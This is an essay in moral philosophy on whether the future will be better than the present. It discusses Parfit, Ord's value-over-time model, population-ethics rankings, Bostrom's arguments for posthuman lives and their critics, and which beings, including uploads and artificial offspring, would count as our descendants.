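# Will the Future Be Better than the Present? Posthuman Descendants and the Meaning of Moral Progress

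## The hope for better descendants, and what "better" can mean

Whether the future will be better than the present is partly a question of fact, about how long humanity will last and what people will do in that time, and partly a question of value, about what makes one state of the world better than another. Most philosophical work on the question dates from the last fifty years and concerns population, human extinction and duties to future generations. Much of it goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), who ended his last book with a hope about the people or posthuman beings who may come after us.

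In a few lines at the end of the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) wrote that life can be wonderful as well as terrible, that we shall have more and more power to make it good, and that human history may be only just beginning. Future people, or "supra-humans", might therefore attain great goods that we cannot now imagine. But humanity first has to survive the risks of the next few centuries, some of which it is creating itself. After that, our descendants, or whatever successors take our place, could end those risks by spreading through the galaxy.

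Few people would dispute that life can be wonderful as well as terrible. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, adds that our best experiences are far better than our average ones, so lives could improve enormously if people spent more time having the best ones. Recent history is evidence that our power is growing. Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, called the present "the hinge of history" because the world has never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and we will soon be able to transform ourselves and our successors as well as our surroundings. Humanity may also have a lot of time left. Ord puts the age of our species at about 300,000 years and the lifespan of a typical species at roughly a million. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and migration to other stars could extend that at least a thousandfold.

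Parfit (1984) made a longer version of the argument more than thirty years earlier, in *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. His reason was that only the war that kills everyone would eliminate humanity's future. He compared the possible history of civilisation to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

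Parfit named two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge acts by the sum of happiness they produce, would mourn the lost happiness. Others care little for that sum and would mourn the loss of what he called, after the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world community. On this view, the highest achievements of these kinds lie ahead, and extinction would prevent them. A review in The New York Review of Books found both concerns in Ord's case for safeguarding humanity. Parfit expected the largest gains in non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen* objects that this is parochial, and that the argument would be stronger if it rested on the whole range of human achievement in understanding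 the world. The objection seems right, and Parfit could accept it without weakening his argument.

The borrowed phrase needs correcting, though, because Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, spoke of truth, beauty, freedom and virtue, and made a good case for them before rejecting it. A man may prefer knowing the truth to half-relying on accepted fictions, even when the truth is more painful. If he later learned that his "truth" was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly. So he wanted a certain relation to reality, which no state of mind could replace. But on cool reflection Sidgwick could justify the importance of such things only by their tendency to make sentient beings happy, and he thought that common sense praises them roughly in proportion to that tendency. He also argued that anyone who counts truth, beauty and freedom as separate ends needs a common standard for weighing them against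 each other and against pain, and he could not construct one. The second of Parfit's two groups still has that problem.

Parfit (2017) submitted *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* the day before he died. In it, he imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and have no children, so that history ends with them. Some pessimists would see nothing bad in this, because most lives contain so much suffering. Parfit granted that their view was "fairly plausible" in earlier centuries, but he answered that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. This hope is easier to grasp than a hope for unimagined goods, since everyone has some idea of what an end to most suffering would mean.

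All these versions are weak where they move from having power to using it well. People who can prevent suffering may not bother. Parfit himself complains in his closing pages that the rich could easily prevent much of the suffering and many of the early deaths of the world's poorest people, for the price of an evening's entertainment, but don't. A power to transform human beings is also a power to make them worse, or more obedient. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) notes that Parfit had earlier said our descendants "might" make the future very good, which falls far short of "will". Mogensen adds that a pessimist can agree entirely about humanity's potential and still predict that humanity will waste it. Parfit did write "if we act wisely", but he attached those words to survival, and a civilisation can survive without being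 good. Times Higher Education's *On What Matters*, a review of the third volume, quotes Parfit's regret at having "said so little about what matters".

### Hope and expectation

How much the weak step damages the argument depends on whether the argument is meant to support hope or expectation. A reasonable hope requires that the thing hoped for be good and possible, while a reasonable expectation requires that it be probable. Parfit's sentence about unimagined goods fits hope better, because he writes that "we can expect" that our descendants "may" achieve great goods, which is to expect only a possibility. In the older book, he similarly defended high hopes for ethics on the ground that nobody can foresee where the subject will go. That is fair, but the same ignorance makes deep fears equally rational.

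Elsewhere he needed more. In the last paper he wrote that, given what our successors *could* achieve over the next million or billion years, the absence of future people would be "likely to be very much worse". But what our successors could achieve does not by itself show what is likely. The comparison of the two nuclear wars has the same gap. If a long future is as likely to be terrible as wonderful, and a terrible future would be as bad as a wonderful one would be good, then a war that kills everyone destroys nothing of positive value on balance beyond the lives it takes.

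The future can have a high expected value even if it will probably be bad. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000 units of value and a nine in ten chance of being worth minus 10. The most probable outcome is bad, but the expected value is 100 minus 9, or 91, so anyone who goes by expected value should work hard to keep the future open. An optimist of this kind need not believe that things will probably turn out well. She does need some estimate of how likely the good and bad outcomes are and how good or bad they would be, whereas a person can hope without estimating either.

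### Four claims about the future

"The future will be better" can mean at least four things:

- Later lives will go better than ours.
- The world at some later time will be better than the world is now.
- The future as a whole will hold more good than bad.
- The future will come close to the best one that was feasible.

A person can hope for any of these or expect it. Strictly speaking, Parfit's statement that future people may achieve great goods doesn't commit him to any of these, because some people could achieve such goods in an otherwise miserable world.

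Ord's paper supplies a picture that keeps most of these claims apart. Draw a graph with time along the bottom and, on the vertical axis, the value of humanity at each moment, v(t). The curve starts at v₀, today's value, and stops at τ, when humanity ends. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height v̄ multiplied by the duration:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

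The future can therefore outweigh the present century by being better at the average moment or by lasting many centuries, and these two factors multiply. Ord thinks each factor might be a billion or more.

On this graph, the claim about a later time concerns a height, the claim about good and bad in the whole concerns an area, and the claim about the best feasible future compares that area with the largest feasible one. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the world now produces 40 units of value a century. In a short future, the figure rises to 60 for one century and then everyone dies. In a long future, it falls to 20 and stays there for ten thousand centuries. The world improves only in the short future, but that future contains 60 units in total and the long one contains 200,000. In a third future, a hundred centuries of misery at minus 10 are followed by five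 at 100. The last generations live in a far better world than ours, but the total is minus 500. If people in the long future could have kept the figure at 1,000 throughout, they achieved 2 percent of the best feasible total, even though good outweighed bad in every century.

Ord derives a less obvious divergence, in which people can reach a better world sooner but get less out of the future as a whole. Suppose that we bring all progress forward by a small time δt. If the end of humanity has an outside cause, such as the sun burning out, the gain is about (v_τ − v₀) × δt, where v₀ is the value today and v_τ is the value at the end. In effect, humanity exchanges some time at today's level for the same amount of time at the final level. If progress itself brings on the end, say through a dangerous technology, then the end comes sooner too, and the change is about −v₀ × δt, because humanity has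 only skipped some time at today's level. This change is a loss as long as today's value is positive.

The curve doesn't directly measure how individual lives go, and it also depends on who counts. Mogensen insists that every being whose interests matter morally contributes to the value of the future, and today the great majority of such beings are animals. Ord's curve tracks humanity, and he notes that including animals would require changing what the vertical axis represents. Human lives could improve for centuries while the world grew worse, if human comfort depended on keeping ever more animals in bad conditions. Mogensen also compares only futures that share our actual past, so he leaves aside whether later good can make up for past suffering.

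Ord notes that this picture works only if value can be meaningfully added up and each part of it belongs to some date. He also notes that the graph leaves out rights and freedoms that matter apart from value.

### What the height measures

Drawing the curve requires a theory of well-being, which says what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Parfit sorted these theories into three families in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (2020) partly credits him for how the subject has flourished since. Hedonists hold that only the quality of experience counts. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

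These theories have different implications for actual people's lives. Parfit mentions George Eliot, who knew that she was a successful novelist but was always dissatisfied with what she had achieved so far. Her success made her life better by most objective lists, and by a preference theory if she wanted to write well. By a hedonist theory, it did so only as far as it made her feel better. The theories would also differ about descendants who felt delighted nearly all the time, wanted only what they already had, and understood almost nothing. Their lives would be superb by hedonist and preference standards, but anyone who shares the truth-lover's preference in Sidgwick's example would think that something had gone badly wrong. According to Parfit, well-being consists at least partly in being happy and avoiding suffering on all plausible theories. Relieving great suffering is therefore an improvement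 by all of these theories, other things being equal, and the dispute is about what else is good.

A theory of well-being gives each life a level, but to rank whole populations we also have to combine those levels. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its levels. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of lives. On a critical-level view, it is the sum after subtracting a fixed positive level from each life's level. Suppose the present world has 8 billion lives at level 5, where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Future A has 80 billion lives at level 3, and future B has 4 billion at level 9.

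| | Lives | Level of each life | Total | Average | Sum above a critical level of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 billion | 5 | 40 billion | 5 | 8 billion |
| Future A | 80 billion | 3 | 240 billion | 3 | −80 billion |
| Future B | 4 billion | 9 | 36 billion | 9 | 20 billion |

On the total view, A is easily the best, although everyone in A is worse off than we are. B, where everyone is far better off, is slightly worse than the present because there are so few people in it. On this view, then, the world can become better while lives get worse, or the reverse. On the average view, and also with a critical level of 4, B is best, followed by the present and then A. But A ranks above B at any critical level below about 2.7. On the total view, B would match A if it lasted almost seven times as long.

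Each of the three views has uncomfortable implications. Sidgwick gave an early statement of the total view, holding that utilitarians should want population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) complains that Sidgwick asserts this without really arguing for it. That is a little harsh, because Sidgwick derives the rule from the premise that happiness on the whole is the ultimate end. But he takes that premise from his definition of utilitarianism, which Quiggin also rejects. The standard objection to the total view is what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. With the numbers above, more than 3.6 trillion lives at level 0.01 would be better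 than B.

Parfit gave several cases against the average view. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, a child born today is more likely to lower the average of all lives ever lived, so research in Egyptology would be relevant to whether to have children. In his Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their tyrants promise to make any children they have suffer slightly less. Those children would raise the average, so on this view people ought to have them. Ord's curve can accommodate an average taken at each moment and added up over time, but not an average over everyone who ever lives, because no part of that average belongs to a particular date. Averaging at each moment removes the Egyptians from the calculation, but the Hell Three objection remains.

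With a critical level, A counts as worse than an empty world, even though all 80 billion of its inhabitants have lives worth living. Parfit considered a milder alternative, a "Valueless Level" below which lives worth living neither add nor subtract value, so A would score zero. Either way, a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion applies to lives just above the level. With the level at 4, for example, more than 200 billion lives at 4.1 would count as better than B. Raising the level makes this conclusion easier to accept, but makes it harder to explain why so many decent lives should add nothing to a world's value, or even reduce it.

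Parfit also described a Lexical View, on which no number of mediocre lives could equal a single blissful one, much as no number of contented pigs could equal the life of Socrates. If level 9 is blissful and level 3 mediocre, B is better than A however large A becomes. This view fits the hope for goods beyond our imagining. But Parfit found its implications implausible too, and in 1984 he admitted that he had not found the theory he wanted.

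Philosophers also disagree about what makes any of these rankings correct. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny it. Parfit was a realist who thought that normativity (the fact that people have reasons to do some things and not others) is either an illusion or involves facts that cannot be reduced to facts of any other kind. In *Reasons and Persons* he took it to be undeniable that a person who wants to survive, and will be killed by a falling rock unless he moves, has a reason to move. If there are reasons of that kind, he argued, it remains open whether some reasons are moral ones. He allowed that only part of morality might be objective. A review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews interprets those volumes as one long argument for the possibility of moral progress, which would help explain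 why a work so concerned with the nature of reasons ends with a hope about the far future.

For a realist, there is a fact about whether descendants who value something we don't care about have found a good that we missed or made a mistake. An anti-realist can also hope for better descendants, but she has to say whose standards she is using: our current ones, the ones we would hold after more thought and information, or the descendants' own. Almost any descendants who were satisfied with themselves would count as an improvement by their own standards.

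## Whether posthuman lives could hold greater goods than ours

Parfit did not describe the great goods he hoped for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, tried to describe some, and to show that most people already want things of the same kind. He begins with three "general central capacities":

- Healthspan is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body.
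- Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics.
- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

Such a capacity is posthuman if it greatly exceeds what any current human being could attain without new technology, and a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A woman who stayed as fit as a thirty-year-old until she was 300 would therefore be posthuman, even with an ordinary mind and temperament. Bostrom allows that she might also be human, in a broad sense of the word.

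He defends two theses. The first is that some possible posthuman modes of being would be very good, where a mode of being is a set of capacities and other general features of a life. The second is that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. Someone could accept the first and deny the second. Suppose the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. It doesn't follow that Bloggs would gain by turning into Haydn, since Bloggs might not survive the change.

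Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels:

- Level 0: nobody can create posthumans.
- Level 1: the attempt would be too risky, expensive or distracting.
- Level 2: posthumans would be bad for society, for example through inequality or conflict with humans.
- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
- Level 4: posthuman lives might be as good as ours or better, but it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans.

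He answers only the objections at levels 3 and 4. A reader could therefore accept both of his theses and still think that any real attempt to create posthumans would end in disaster.

### Health, cognition and emotion

Bostrom looks for signs that people already want more of each capacity, then argues that they have no reason to stop wanting more at the present human limit. People show that they want health in many ways, such as paying for air bags and medical research and demanding higher wages for dangerous work. One analysis he cites used choices like these to estimate the median value of a statistical life for American workers at about $7 million.

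People sound less keen on living longer when pollsters ask them directly. In a 2005 poll for ABC News and USA Today, only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. The pollsters then asked them to imagine that they could reach 100, but only by watching their diet, exercising, not smoking, and avoiding alcohol and stress. 64 percent thought it would be worth it. It is odd that more people wanted a long life when it required sacrifices. Bostrom admits that nobody knows for sure why, but he suggests that the first question sounded like idle speculation, so respondents gave the answer that showed they had come to terms with death, whereas the second sounded like a practical choice.

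A simpler explanation may be that the earlier question told people to go by their own expectations of old age, and many expect to be frail, whereas a lifetime of exercise and careful eating suggests reaching 100 in decent shape. Whichever explanation is right, the 27 percent figure is poor evidence that most people would refuse a longer life in good health. Because the pollsters did not offer full health, let alone centuries of it, the 64 percent figure is also poor evidence that most people want a posthuman life.

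Bostrom has better evidence from people who are already old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 percent would not trade any time in their current health for a shorter life in excellent health. Another 27.8 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. He compares them with paraplegic people, most of whom find their lives worth living, although many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live that way. He thinks people who live a life generally judge its value better than people who only imagine it. But he notes that an irrational fear of death could distort the judgment of people close to it. A more basic limit is that the evidence covers only ages that people have reached.

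For cognition, Bostrom relies on personal observation, as he acknowledges. Extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value as people gain more of it, whereas a hundred dollars does much less for a millionaire than for a pauper. Gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. Bostrom guesses that this would be true even in lifelong solitary confinement, where practice could bring no money or fame. He notes that people may have become excellent because they always cared more, in which case their eagerness doesn't show that they know something others don't. Even without that evidence, if each gain in ability is worth having right up to the top of the human range, it would be a strange coincidence if further gains were worth nothing. But this argument supports the value of gains slightly beyond the human range much better than the value of gains far beyond it.

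Emotion is the hardest case, because people disagree about what kind of character is excellent. Curing someone's suicidal depression clearly improves her emotional capacity, but it is less clear what would improve a contented person's. Bostrom looks to the changes people already strive for, such as becoming calmer or more sympathetic, or overcoming prejudice and fear, and he allows that many different characters could be excellent. He also suspects that there are valuable emotions no human brain can produce. Young children cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and adults may be equally unable to appreciate feelings that posthumans could have. Yet he takes no firm stand on whether posthuman emotional capacities are possible. He instead notes that most people are far less happy than the happiest humans alive, which supports improvement within the human range.

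Theories of well-being give different weights to emotion, cognition and healthy lifespan. Better emotions matter most under hedonism, and better cognition matters most under objective-list theories that include knowledge and achievement. Extra healthy years are good under any theory if people fill them with what that theory counts as good.

### From possible lives to probable ones

One good example would be enough to establish that *some* possible posthuman modes of being would be very good. That thesis is compatible with any number of wretched ones, and Bostrom himself says that some of the possibilities are horrible. He hedges his thesis about us even more, claiming only that for most people now alive, it *could* be good to become posthuman in some *possible* way. Neither thesis implies anything about how probable the good modes are or how many people would ever live in them. Similarly,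 the fact that some possible marriages would be very happy may give a single person a reason to look for a partner, but she can't infer from it what her own marriage will be like.

Bostrom also assumes a posthuman society that suits its members roughly as well as ours suits us, though he says this is not a prediction. If his argument works, it refutes the view that a posthuman life must be worse than a human one. It also gives people something to aim at, as he hopes it will. But a forecast needs further premises about what people will choose and be able to control.

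Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, illustrates this gap with an example from H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*. In the novel's distant future, humanity has split into the Eloi, who are pretty, idle and childlike, and the Morlocks, who live underground, tend the machines and eat the Eloi. Both species descend from humans and seem worse than us. Bostrom can easily reply that neither is posthuman in his sense, because neither greatly exceeds us in health, intellect or feeling. But this reply only settles how to use the word "posthuman", and our actual descendants might still resemble the Eloi.

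How bad that would be depends on what makes a life good. The Eloi play in the sun and want very little, so hedonists and preference-satisfaction theorists might rate their lives quite highly up to the point when the Morlocks take them for food. The loss is much clearer on an objective-list theory that includes knowledge and achievement.

Holm concludes that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future is ethically desirable. That seems too strong for nearer possibilities, such as an extra century of healthy life, whose value to an ordinary person isn't so hard to assess. The conclusion is more plausible for distant possibilities, which are the ones the hope for unimagined goods is about.

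### Unimaginable goods and unimaginable evils

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, had already argued that such goods probably exist. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, with our philosophies, ambitions and complicated relationships. Our biology presumably limits us too. We cannot picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to us are therefore probably a tiny part of what is possible, and the rest may well include extremely valuable ways of living.

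In the 2008 paper, Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge tells them about plains, forests and a sea. They have not explored any of this land, but it is so vast and varied that they can reasonably expect to find great resources somewhere in it.

His notation helps to test this argument. Let S_H be the set of modes of being open to someone with human capacities, and S_P the set open to someone with posthuman ones. If posthumans could still live in every way that humans can, then S_P contains S_H, so its best mode is at least as good as the best in S_H, and its worst is at least as bad as the worst in S_H. The more varied S_P is, the more likely it is to contain something better than the best human mode, and also something worse than the worst. Similarly, the villagers should expect new predators and diseases as well as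 new resources. A mind with richer feelings might suffer in ways that no human can, and someone who lived for ten thousand years could suffer for that long.

Choice could break this symmetry. Suppose that human modes of being are worth 10 each, while half of the modes beyond our range are worth 100 and half are worth minus 100. A person assigned one of the new modes at random could expect a value of zero, so she would do better to stay as she is. If she could inspect them and choose, she would get 100. A wider range of options therefore helps people if they can recognise the good ones in advance and nobody else can force them into the bad ones. But parents who design a child's capacities make the choice for her, and a person who alters her own mind may lose the judgment she would need to notice a mistake. Bostrom warns that the technologies involved could cause enormous harm, including extinction,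 and he recommends exploring the posthuman realm in careful steps.

A good that nobody can conceive of also gives weak guidance about what to do. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari argues that an unknown cannot be a reason. He rejects what he calls the beneficence argument, which says that we should become posthuman because posthumans will be better off. He contends that posthumanity would be the combined result of countless choices by people with different values, so a person who endorses it doesn't know what she is endorsing.

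Competition makes the result even less predictable. Vaccari borrows an example in which a hundred similar people compete for a fixed supply of jobs or money. If fifty of them enhance themselves, the rest, including those who never wanted enhancement, have to do the same or lose out.

As a general claim, "an unknown cannot be a reason" is false. Parents don't know what their children will do with an education, but they have good reason to provide one, because it helps in most of the lives the children might lead. Vaccari's claim is more plausible when we cannot say whether good results are more likely than bad ones. The unknown then supports neither side. Vaccari accepts this and uses the same argument against critics who reject enhancement because they expect an appalling posthuman future.

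Bostrom tries to show that unimagined goods are less alien than they seem. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that a person's values are exactly the things she would wish to desire if she were fully acquainted with them and thought as clearly as she could. By this test, some posthuman goods may already be among our values, although we cannot yet appreciate them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar illustrates the idea with a music-lover who doesn't yet know Bach's Mass in B Minor but would enjoy it if he did.

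But according to Vaccari, Agar thinks that Bostrom's use of the theory counts too many things as values. Posthumans with a keener sense of smell might consider the smell of dog excrement one of their finer pleasures. That wouldn't mean that we value the smell now, or that we should engineer our children to love it. Agar compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house without seeing it.

The music-lover can hear the Mass with the ears and tastes he already has, but acquaintance with a posthuman good may require new faculties, which may bring new tastes. If a person then approves of the change, she may have learned something, or the procedure may only have altered what she likes. Lewis's test cannot distinguish these possibilities unless someone specifies which alterations count. Romantic love falls awkwardly between the two cases. An adolescent comes to care about it partly because her body changes,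 yet few adults think this makes their caring about it a mistake.

Hedonists can ignore the difficulty because they think a pleasure is good for the person who feels it, wherever her tastes came from. Preference-satisfaction theorists have to decide whether her old preferences or her new ones count. On an objective-list theory, something could be good even if no one has thought of it, but no one can add it to the list until someone does.

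### Capacities and benefits

Vaccari's other main objection is that a greater capacity may bring no benefit. He takes an example from Allen Buchanan and colleagues about Cynthia, whose gift for understanding other people could have made her a kind social worker. Instead, she sells non-existent properties to vulnerable retirees. Vaccari adds the example of a mathematical genius whose parents enhanced him, but who would rather drink beer and watch soap operas, or who is depressed and ruins the lives of everyone around him.

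Bostrom holds that posthuman capacities are valuable in the way health and money are. They normally improve a life, although a rich man may be murdered for his money. This seems a fair answer to the case of the genius, but it doesn't help much with Cynthia. She harms other people, and Bostrom considers only how good a life is for the person who lives it. On a hedonist or preference theory, her life may be going very well. If virtue belongs on the objective list, her own life is worse for what she does, so emotional enhancement may need to come with an improvement in character.

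According to Vaccari, the beneficence argument also needs values that nearly everyone shares, and he finds no basis for them in Bostrom's work. He argues that even if memory is good in itself, it doesn't follow that more memory is better. Bostrom can't appeal to agreement either, since transhumanist ideas have had little impact in Latin America and a mostly negative or indifferent reception in Japan. These points weaken the case for a collective project of making humanity posthuman. They weaken Bostrom's own theses much less, since those require only that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

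### Human values and human nature

Agar objects instead that radical enhancement would destroy things that humans rightly value. He accepts moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, but rejects enhancement far beyond them. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) examines the case Agar made for this position in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). The case rests on what Agar calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. On this view, humans should judge enhancements by human standards. Agar grants that humans want longer lives and sharper minds, but he thinks that large doses of either would crowd out other things they want. People who expected to live for thousands of years might lose their attachment to the people and causes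 they now love. They might also become so afraid of a fatal accident that they hardly dared to do anything.

The prediction about fear is speculative, as Blackford says. Some of its support comes from the life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey, who admits to a fear of driving, but that fear may be peculiar to him. Blackford also doubts that humans share enough values to judge enhancement by. Nearly all societies care about security, kin and some aspects of individual flourishing, but otherwise they differ a great deal. The values humans do share may include a dislike of their own limits and need not include a wish to remain human.

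Agar's argument about culture is better. Bostrom expects that posthumans could still enjoy simple things, just as someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. In *Book review*, a discussion of *Humanity's End*, Bronstein (2010) sides with Agar. He replies that humans share some kinds of relationship with chimpanzees, yet few of us take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. Bostrom's fallback is that posthumans could create new cultural riches. That should satisfy a hedonist, but it won't console someone who wants people to go on loving Mozart.

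Blackford thinks Agar's strongest point concerns "transformative change", which alters the standards by which a person judges her own life. A woman might choose enhancement when it is unwise by her present values, then be glad of it later because her values have changed. Blackford answers that people accept such changes all the time when they have children, join the army or train as doctors. They manage this partly because they have watched others do it, but nobody has yet watched anyone become posthuman. Radical enhancement is therefore more like an open-ended adventure than the pursuit of a familiar ambition, and he wants humanity to approach it through moderate enhancements, taking stock after each one. That seems sensible, though small steps protect people better from sudden disaster than from a slow change in the values they use to judge each step.

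If Agar is right about species relativism, posthuman lives might still be excellent for posthumans, so his objection mainly concerns whether we should want such lives for ourselves. It is strongest under a preference theory that counts only our present preferences. Hedonists will reject species relativism, since they think pleasure is good for any creature that can feel it. Objective-list theorists have to say whether the same list applies to every species.

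A related objection appeals to human nature. It would not be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron, or for a fly to start living like a raven. Perhaps any living thing does best by flourishing as the kind of thing it is, fulfilling its natural end, or *telos*. Bostrom replies that people have literal interests, which depend partly on what they care about, while plants have interests only metaphorically, as when we say that a squeaky wheel would benefit from oil. Facts about human nature give us some reasons, but these may last only as long as the facts do. For example, humans have reason to sleep because they need to, but this is no reason to remain creatures that need sleep.

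Bostrom then asks what the human telos could be. If it is to spread our genes, the best plan for a man today might be to donate as much sperm as possible, but Bostrom knows of no moral philosopher who thinks a good life consists of this. If it is to develop and use our reason, as Aristotle thought, that supports cognitive enhancement. Bostrom also rejects an argument some of his allies like, that humans should surpass their limits because it is human nature to do so. He doubts that it is, and thinks so much of human nature is bad that we have no reason to think a trait good because it is natural.

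Besides these two candidates, someone might say that a human life flourishes through a certain course of childhood, maturity and decline. Blackford recounts an exchange in which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler says we should embrace our mortality, and Niko Kolodny asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Defenders of a human telos need to answer Kolodny's question. Blackford also cites Buchanan's observation that we can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad, which suggests that our standard of goodness is partly independent of it. The telos objection is strong for objective-list theorists who derive their list from human nature. It has little force for hedonists, and on a preference theory it matters only for people who want to live in the natural way.

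### Remaining the same person

A posthuman life, however good, doesn't benefit a person who doesn't survive to live it. Longer health alone doesn't seem to threaten a person's survival. Bostrom imagines scientists disabling the ageing process in his cells while he sleeps. He might worry about not waking up if the procedure failed, but not if it succeeded.

Walter Glannon questions whether very long lives are desirable. He argues that we have a self-interested reason to care about a future stage of our lives only if memories and intentions connect it to the present one, and that such connections could not span 200 years or so. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting several centuries and that technology might also improve memory. He adds that, on Glannon's view, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since small children don't plan decades ahead and adults don't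 remember what being a small child was like.

Large gains in cognition or emotion are a harder case. Bostrom says identity would be safest if the changes came gradually and added capacities without removing old ones, and if the person chose each step freely and competently. She would also still be able to use her old capacities from time to time. She would keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the whole change would fit her understanding of her own life.

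He doesn't think all these conditions have to hold, because growing up is also a radical change. If our standard of identity is generous, a person survives the change from infant to adult and could survive an equally large change into a posthuman. If our standard is strict, she survives neither change, but losing identity in that sense cannot be so bad, since nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to grow up.

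This comparison works best for posthumans who are not very different from us, so it is in tension with the argument from unimaginable goods. The more a person keeps of her old desires, relationships and self-understanding, the more her new life is likely to resemble a human one. The goods we are least able to understand may be available only to someone who has kept very little of these. Bostrom recognises a version of this problem and compares it to Christian teaching about purification before heaven, which a sceptic may doubt leaves the soul the same person. He allows that we might be satisfied if only some parts of ourselves survived and flourished.

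On a preference theory, the objection is strong for anyone who strongly wants to stay as she is, or whose commitments require it. Bostrom's example is Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife. One of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman, so doing so might be bad for him on balance, even if it made him healthier and wiser. We can use hedonist and objective-list theories to judge how good the posthuman life would be, but we need a separate account of identity to know whether it would still be his.

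People who were born posthuman would not have to survive any such transformation. Bostrom points out that even if we could not become posthuman ourselves, we may want future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. Parfit's hope was for future people and "supra-humans", so it doesn't depend on whether anyone now alive could become supra-human.

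## Who counts as a descendant

Parfit hoped for great goods in the lives of future people or "supra-humans", but he didn't say how these beings must be related to us. Suppose that humanity dies out in the next century, and that ten million years later a species from another galaxy settles the Milky Way and lives splendidly there. Anyone who cares about well-being should be glad of that. But it would be odd for the last humans to think that this fulfilled their hopes for the human future. Those hopes seem to require some link between us and the beings who flourish. There are at least four candidates:

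- Biological descent: they come from us by birth.
- Gradual transformation: they come from us through a series of small changes, with or without births.
- Inherited values or culture: they learn from us what to care about.
- Mere succession: they come after us and take our place.

Which of four kinds of being count as our descendants depends on which of these links we use. Slowly enhanced grandchildren come from a line in which each generation of parents alters its children only a little, but after many generations the children are posthuman. An uploaded mind is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Artificial minds raised in human culture aren't copies of anyone's brain, but they grow up with our languages, arts and ideals. The fourth kind, aliens, have no connection to us.

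| | Enhanced grandchildren | Uploaded minds | Artificial minds raised in human culture | Aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradual transformation | Yes | Only if the brain changes bit by bit | No | No |
| Inherited values or culture | Usually | Yes, at least at first | Yes, if the upbringing works | Only if they learn from what we leave behind |
| Mere succession | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

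Defining our descendants by biology gives strange results. It excludes an uploaded woman who remembers her childhood and is still working on her novel, but includes H. G. Wells's Morlocks, who eat the Eloi, who also descend from humans. If gradual transformation is enough, the woman could count, but small changes can add up to a change of any size. Humans evolved from fish through small changes, yet human achievements such as symphonies don't fulfil anything that mattered to fish.

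### Inherited culture

The case for culture starts from two thought experiments by Samuel Scheffler. In one, you will live a full life, but a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. In the other, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but the present generation is the last. Scheffler thinks both prospects would fill people with despair, and many of their projects would lose their value. He concludes that much of the meaning in our lives depends on a "collective afterlife", the lives of those who go on after us.

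The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that this afterlife need not be human. People with no children would also despair at universal infertility, so he infers that genetic ties don't matter. Later beings do need to think and value roughly as we do, and to carry on our knowledge, art and traditions. Artificial offspring could do this, and might do it better, because they could be less vulnerable to disease and decay. Danaher stresses that his argument concerns the meaning of our lives now, not the good of the offspring.

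The infertility case doesn't quite support the inference. It shows that people care about more than their own family line, but our species and our culture end together in this case, so we can't tell which we would miss. A better test would make everyone infertile while artificial children grew up in human homes and argued about human novels. Danaher's argument requires most of the despair to disappear in this version. It might for a novelist who wants readers. But Danaher also gives curing cancer as an example of work that needs a future, and offspring who are immune to human diseases would not need a cure.

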